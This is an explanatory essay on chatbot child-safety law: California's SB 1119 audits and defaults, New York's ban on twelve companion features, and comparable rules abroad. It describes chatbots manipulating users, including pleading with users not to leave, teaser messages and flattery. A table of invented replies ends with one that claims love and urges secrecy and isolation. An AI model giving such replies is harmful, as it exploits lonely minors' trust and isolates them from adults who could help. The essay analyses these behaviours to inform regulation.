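An independent auditor must check a large company's chatbots by January 2029 and every two years after that. A new chatbot released after January 2029 needs an audit before its public release, and so does a substantial change that increases the risk to children. SB 1119 contains two versions of the audit section, and which one applies depends on whether another bill, AB 1405, takes effect by January 2027. CIO Dive describes AB 1405 as creating a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence. Newsom signed AB 1405 the day before SB 1119, so the version that leaves those standards to AB 1405 should apply.

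The homework company is exempt until 2032 because its revenue is under $500 million. Most dedicated companion apps are probably exempt too, including some of those that most often tried to keep users from leaving in the Harvard audit. In the early years, the requirement will mainly apply to general assistants from the largest companies. This spares startups a heavy cost but exempts much of the market where the evidence of manipulative design is strongest.

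The auditor reports on whether the company set up the required policies and followed them, and on how it tested its protections. This may not show how the chatbot treats a lonely 13-year-old. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology told CIO Dive that safety audits work best against a defined standard, and there is hardly one yet for emotional harm. TechNet argued that outside audits are expensive and don't necessarily make products safer than good internal testing does. But the Harvard audit of goodbyes suggests that outside tests can be simple and still find problems.

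The public will see only a high-level summary of each audit. The attorney general gets a longer summary and can request the full report for cause, but must keep it confidential. The June draft would also have let approved researchers study anonymised audit data. The final law omits this provision, which removes a good chance of finding out which of the law's safeguards work.

Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one. If the homework company carelessly left notifications on for 2,000 students, it could owe up to $10 million, a quarter of its annual revenue. Children and parents can sue over violations of the rules on crisis protocols, safeguards, default settings, AI notices and replies, but only if the child suffered actual harm. Financial harm must exceed $1,000, and emotional harm must amount to serious distress.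 SB 243 lets anyone with a legally recognised injury recover at least $1,000 per violation, so SB 1119 makes some private claims harder.

### The case against age checks

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a technology policy think tank, has made the most developed argument against laws like this one. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, Ambrose (2026) accepts that child suicides and other recent events show a need for regulation, but argues that legislators are copying age verification, content restrictions and bans from social media, where these measures cut children off from benefits without addressing the actual risks. Ambrose adds that age checks for all users inconvenience adults and force companies to collect more personal information. Ambrose also opposes time limits set by law, and warns that nearly 100 state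 chatbot bills could leave companies with rules that differ from state to state.

ITIF's alternative is an optional "child flag" that parents set once on a device, together with parental controls that include time limits. A federal bill from Senators Ted Cruz and Brian Schatz takes a similar approach to controls. ITIF's plan resembles California's system in that both send apps a signal from the device and let parents adjust the settings. They differ most when a parent does nothing. In that case, ITIF's plan gives the child the same chatbot as an adult, while California's gives the restricted one to a child whom the signal identifies.

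The California Initiative for Technology & Democracy, which supports SB 1119, made the same point to legislators, saying that strict defaults help parents who "cannot realistically keep up with every new parental control". That seems right, particularly for teenagers who don't get on with their parents, since those parents may be among the least likely to link an account. Ambrose's warning about exclusion is harder to answer, because the law gives companies an easy way to turn minors away. Oakland Privacy, a civil liberties group, suggested applying the bill to users of all ages, which would remove much of the need for age checks but also restrict adults.

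Parental controls can also become surveillance. A teenager might use a chatbot to try out new pronouns or ask about an abusive parent, and an alert or data request could expose this to the wrong person. SB 1119 doesn't require companies to show parents transcripts, but it preserves parents' right to request a child's data under state privacy law. The June draft would have sent linked parents an alert within 12 hours of a substantial risk of any covered harm. It was a clear improvement to later limit this requirement to imminent self-harm and add an exception for danger at home, but the separate duty to notify a parent after serious self-harm doesn't include that exception.

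### Challenges in court and in Congress

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have sued to block SB 1119. A likely model for a challenge is the litigation by Meta, TikTok and Google over a separate California law, due to take effect in January, that bans addictive social media features for children (Lecher, 2026, *California's new teen social media law challenged in court*). The companies argue that the law violates the First Amendment and conflicts with Section 230, the federal law that shields websites from liability for what their users post, according to Law360's *Meta, TikTok, Google Say Calif. Teen Feed Ban Is Censorship*. Section 230 fits a chatbot less well, because the company's own software writes the replies.

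The free-speech argument could be more serious. In 2024, the US Supreme Court indicated that the First Amendment protects social media platforms' editorial choices even when algorithms carry them out. Justice Amy Coney Barrett suggested in a separate opinion that this protection may weaken when an AI system makes the choice itself. The Assembly committee's staff relied on this reasoning and added that the bill mostly covers things an adult could get into legal trouble for saying to a child. That is true of sexual messages but not of excessive praise, and it doesn't help defend a two-hour limit on access to a homework tool. Under the law, if a court struck down one part, the rest would stand.

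Congress could override (pre-empt) state law. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, circulated a draft bill that would do this for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) describes the draft as covering state laws on AI development, which might not include rules on how a finished chatbot treats children.

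*White House offers to trade state AI preemption* (Stan, 2026) reports that the White House was also negotiating a wider deal that month, offering to support federal online safety and age-verification laws in exchange for blocking state AI laws. Such a deal could replace California's rules on default settings and audits while keeping the age checks that ITIF dislikes most. Newsom was still urging the federal government to write national rules when he signed the audit bills in September.

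## New York's ban on listed chatbot features, and rules abroad

California's law mostly requires companies to assess risks, restrict default settings and take reasonable measures. New York's law instead bans twelve chatbot features in conversations with anyone under 18. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 28 October 2026, and it takes effect about nine weeks later, on 1 January 2027. According to the New York State Senate's *State Senator Kristen Gonzalez Introduces Bill*, the sponsor developed it with Common Sense Media and the state attorney general, whose office will enforce it.

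### The twelve features

The features in the final text, the New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (2026), fall roughly into seven areas, though the text doesn't group them.

| Area | What the chatbot must not do |
|---|---|
| Posing as a person | Suggest that it is a real or fictional character who is human, alive or has human emotions |
| Posing as a person | Deceive minors about being a machine without feelings |
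| Relationship | State or imply that it has a personal or professional relationship with the user, or authority over them |
| Relationship | Frame replies as its own opinions or as emotional appeals, even if the user asks for them |
| Relationship | Flatter the user or be sycophantic |
| Relationship | Raise the user's emotions unprompted, beyond a direct response |
| Relationship | Simulate companionship or deceive minors in any other way that the attorney general lists by regulation |
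| Memory | Use health or personal information that the user gave over 12 hours ago or in an earlier session |
| Prolonging use | Optimise engagement in a way that overrides its safety guardrails |
| Self-harm and drugs | Endorse, promote or facilitate suicide, self-harm, disordered eating, or illegal or abusive use of drugs or alcohol |
| Isolation | Encourage secrecy about the chats, self-isolation, or not seeking help from professionals or suitable adults |
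| Sexual content | Produce, describe or facilitate sexually explicit conduct or child sexual abuse material |

The law applies to any generative AI system that converses in ordinary language and gives "ongoing, adaptive responses", so it covers ChatGPT as well as Replika. It exempts chatbots offered solely for customer service, or solely for research, efficiency or technical help, if they can't respond on other topics. It also exempts systems that businesses use internally. A homework helper limited to algebra might be exempt, but it wouldn't be if it could also discuss a bad day at school.

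The rule on prolonging use is narrow. A company may still train a chatbot to keep teenagers talking, as Chai did, provided the replies don't override a safety guardrail or break another rule. In the farewell experiment by De Freitas and colleagues, the chatbot that pleaded with users to stay would violate the ban on emotional appeals. The more effective tactic, hinting at one more thing before the user left, might be legal. New York's list also includes no time limit or rule on notifications.

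### Age checks and enforcement

A company may offer the listed features to a user only if it has checked the user's age by an acceptable method and doesn't know the user to be a minor. A typed birthdate is not enough, because the law accepts users' own word only when they say they are minors. If a 15-year-old gets past a reasonable check, the company has met both conditions and is not liable. A company that never checked is liable even if it didn't know the user's age.

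In practice, adults who don't take an age check must get the restricted version too. Companies have to offer more than one way to check age, and at least one method must either work without government identification or keep the user anonymous to the company. They must delete the information collected for the check immediately afterwards, unless another law requires them to keep it. These requirements on methods apply until the attorney general's rules on age checks take effect.

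In *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*, a memo on an earlier version of the bill, the Business Council, a New York employers' group, objected that a law triggered by "actual knowledge" of a user's age shouldn't also require age checks on everyone. The knowledge test and the checks can work together, since the test protects a company that checked a user's age and got it wrong. But the Council is right that the checks also burden adults.

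The attorney general can sue a company that has broken the law or is about to, and seek an injunction, damages, repayment of profits and up to $25,000 per violation. A court can also order the company to destroy unlawfully obtained data and any algorithm trained on it. That could hurt a large company more than a fine, because retraining a model is expensive. The attorney general's office must also run a website for complaints.

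Families cannot sue under this law. The January version, New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026), would have let them. If a user had harmed themselves after a chatbot encouraged it, the court would have presumed that the chatbot contributed unless the company showed otherwise. That would have eased the difficulty of proving causation, which made the cases against Character.AI and OpenAI so uncertain. Legislators removed the provision, though families can still bring product liability claims like Megan Garcia's.

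### Four replies to a lonely 14-year-old

Suppose a 14-year-old in Buffalo types, "Nobody sat with me at lunch again." The replies below are invented, and the verdicts on whether the law allows them are only interpretations of its text, since no court has interpreted it yet.

| Invented reply | Likely verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "Being left out can hurt. Could you ask one classmate to eat with you tomorrow, or talk to a teacher?" | Allowed | It responds to what the user wrote and claims no feelings |
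| "I'm glad you told me. That took courage." | Unclear | "I'm glad" may suggest an emotion, and the praise may count as flattery |
| "Is this like last week, when you were upset about your dad?" | Banned | It uses a personal matter from an earlier session |
| "You don't need them. I love you. Let's keep this between us." | Banned | It claims love and a relationship, and encourages isolation and secrecy |

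"I'm glad you told me" is hard to classify under New York's ban. A school counsellor might say the same thing, and the words could make it easier for a student to tell a parent next. They could also start to make the chatbot the only one the student tells. *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care* (Brinsa, 2026) reports a similar example from the Future of Privacy Forum, a policy group: "I'm proud of you for telling me that." A cautious company could write "It can help to tell someone" instead, which is close to the transparent style in Kim and colleagues' study. The line from the study's warmer chatbot, "I care, and I'm always here to listen to you, anytime", would almost certainly be illegal.

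The question about the student's father is illegal even though it might be kind, because the rule on memory has no exception for good reasons. Brinsa relays another of the Forum's examples, in which a child mentions a peanut allergy and asks the next day about a candy bar containing peanuts. The chatbot may be barred from using the earlier message to warn the child.

The same problem could affect OpenAI's "safety summaries", which carry signs of serious danger from one conversation into later ones, because this looks like using information about a user's mental health from a previous session. The new law leaves in place New York's separate 2025 law on AI companions, which requires protocols for users who express thoughts of self-harm, so a court might allow the summaries, but an explicit exception for safety would have been better.

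### Defining manipulation and proving a breach

Whether a reply manipulates someone depends on how it influences them, and its wording may not show that. New York avoids defining manipulation by banning certain kinds of reply, whatever the company intended and whether or not anyone was hurt. Even the rule on deceiving minors requires only a "capacity or tendency to deceive", and it protects "credulous and unthinking" minors. This makes a case much easier to bring than Garcia's, because the attorney general doesn't have to explain why a particular child came to harm. But the list includes some harmless replies and misses some manipulative ones, such as the teaser.

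A saved conversation makes it easy to prove what a chatbot wrote, but most conversations are private, and the same message can get a different reply each time. Investigators could pose as 14-year-olds, as Common Sense Media's testers did, and count the replies that break a rule. If one reply in 1,000 breaks it, 200 test messages have an 18% chance of producing a violation, and investigators would need about 3,000 messages for a 95% chance. At that rate, a company sending minors a million replies a day would still break the rule about 1,000 times daily. The maximum penalty, at $25,000 per violation, would be $25 million a day.

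It's uncertain whether the law works that way. It bans design features that generate the listed replies "at any point" in an interaction, and Brinsa reports the Forum's concern that a single unexpected reply could make a company liable. A company could answer that a stray sentence is not a "design feature". That reading seems fair, but it would require the attorney general to have evidence about the design, such as the chatbot's instructions or a pattern across many conversations. Having to find that evidence would bring back some of the difficulty the list was meant to avoid.

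### Whether the list is too vague

American law requires a rule to give people fair notice of what it forbids. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told the Associated Press that several of New York's categories are broad or undefined, leaving it unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins" (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*).

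CCIA (2026), a technology trade association, asked Hochul to veto the bill for similar reasons. It warned that companies would withdraw tutoring and special education tools that use encouragement to motivate students, and that some minors would move to foreign or underground companion chatbots. Nobody can test these predictions until the law is in effect. The second is plausible because teenagers had many other apps available when Character.AI ended open-ended chat for them.

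The Business Council feared that the ban on emotional questions would cover "How can I help you today?", but that question doesn't ask about emotions. Its example of a tutor saying "I think you did a great job on that answer" is stronger, because the sentence is framed as an opinion and might be flattery.

In response to some of the criticism, legislators dropped a ban on chatbots calling themselves "I", which the Business Council had said would disrupt ordinary conversation, and added the exemption for research and technical help. But they broadened the January version's ban on flattery that took priority over the user's safety into a ban on all flattery. The attorney general can clarify the terms by regulation, and a few worked examples for tutors would help. The Business Council sees the related power to add new features as a risk because the list could keep changing.

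The group also wanted to protect companies whose chatbots clearly disclose that they are AI. The experimental evidence is against this, since an AI label didn't make a chatbot less persuasive. The group also asked that companies get a chance to correct a violation before paying a penalty. That request is more reasonable, at least for violations involving flattery, but the final law doesn't give companies that chance.

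### Whether it restricts free speech

NetChoice (2026), a trade association of online businesses, made the most detailed free-speech argument in testimony against a similar bill in Connecticut. It argued that a rule that depends on what a chatbot says restricts speech based on its content. Courts apply strict scrutiny to such rules, so a state must show that it has a compelling reason and has restricted no more speech than necessary. NetChoice also argued that age checks make adults give up personal information before they can receive lawful speech.

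This argument works only if a chatbot's output counts as speech, which the judge in Garcia's case left undecided in 2025. *Same old playbook, new target*, an article from the free-speech group FIRE, argues that the First Amendment protects the people involved, both the developer who designs a chatbot and the user who chooses what to ask it, even though software writes the answer.

New York's best defense differs from rule to rule. The state has a strong case on sexual content because in 2025 the US Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring age checks on pornography sites. To defend the ban on chatbots claiming to be human, the state can argue that a company has no right to mislead children about what it is selling.

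The bans on flattery and opinions are harder to defend, because such speech is neither sexual nor necessarily false. In 2011 the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors, holding that a state can't create new categories of forbidden speech just because the audience is young. New York could respond that its rule on opinions removes only the pretence that a chatbot has them. A student still gets the same criticism, because the chatbot may write "The second verse is stronger" as long as it leaves out "I think".

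That defence doesn't work for fiction. A history app that lets a class interview Abraham Lincoln suggests that the chatbot is a human character, and the law has no exception for role-play that a student has asked for and understands. This rule seems to reach furthest beyond the harm that prompted it. If a court struck it down, the rest of the law would remain.

No one appears to have challenged the law in court as of early December 2026. In November, NetChoice sued New York over a different law, which requires warning messages on websites (Foster, *NetChoice Sues New York*, 2026). Other states are likely to watch any challenge closely, since Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) lists about 126 chatbot bills in 37 states this year.

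### China, Europe, Australia and the UK

Other governments have made different choices about what to ban and what a regulator has to prove.

| Place | Main rule for minors | Must anyone prove intent or harm? | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York | No listed features | Neither | From 1 January 2027 |
| China | No virtual partners or relatives | Neither | Since 15 July 2026 |
| European Union | No harmful manipulation or exploitation of age | Not intent, but significant harm or its likelihood | Since 2 February 2025 |
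| Australia | No sexual or self-harm material from chatbots | Neither | Since 9 March 2026 |
| United Kingdom | Protection from harmful content on the services covered | Neither | Since 25 July 2025 |

China's Interim Measures on human-like interactive AI address emotional dependence most directly. The December 2025 draft barred companies from making it a design goal to replace human contact, control users' psychology or induce dependence. It also required them to assess users' emotions and dependence, step in when either became extreme, remind users to pause after two hours and let them leave easily. The final version bars companies from offering minors virtual partners or relatives, whether or not the minors become dependent on them.

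Dependence itself is harder to regulate. A company can intervene only if it monitors how users feel, so a rule meant to limit emotionally responsive AI also requires companies to read emotions more closely. The obvious signals may also be misleading. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, some adults grew more attached to a chatbot while enjoying it less, so a company that tracked only enjoyment would miss their growing attachment.

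The EU's AI Act comes closest to defining manipulation. It bans manipulative or deceptive techniques that materially distort people's behaviour by impairing their ability to make an informed decision. A separate ban covers exploiting a vulnerability due to age. The distortion can be the aim or the effect, so a regulator doesn't have to prove intent. But the practice must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. A single message saying "I love you. Let's keep this between us" would probably not meet that standard, though months of such messages to an isolated child might. Kirk and colleagues found no average effect on adults' emotional health, which suggests that harm could be difficult to demonstrate.

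The Act also bans AI that infers emotions in schools and workplaces, except for medical or safety reasons. The European Commission's guidelines limit the ban to inferences from biometric data, such as a face, a voice or a pulse. A school could not use a headset like the one in the Adelaide experiment to read students' moods, but it could use a chatbot that recognises frustration from typed messages, as most emotionally responsive chatbots do.

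Australia regulates the content companion chatbots produce rather than the relationships they form with users. Under industry codes that its eSafety Commissioner enforces, the chatbots must check users' ages and keep minors away from sexually explicit material and material that encourages suicide, self-harm or disordered eating. Penalties can reach A$49.5 million. These duties are easier to define than a ban on flattery, but a chatbot could comply with them and still tell a 14-year-old every night that it loves them.

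The UK's Online Safety Act has a similar focus, but Parliament wrote it mainly for search engines and services where users encounter one another's content. It covers an app on which people publish characters for others to talk to, but it may not cover a chatbot that talks to each user privately and doesn't search the web. In February 2026 the government promised to extend the Act's duties on illegal content to all chatbots. Those duties still wouldn't cover most emotional manipulation, because it isn't illegal.
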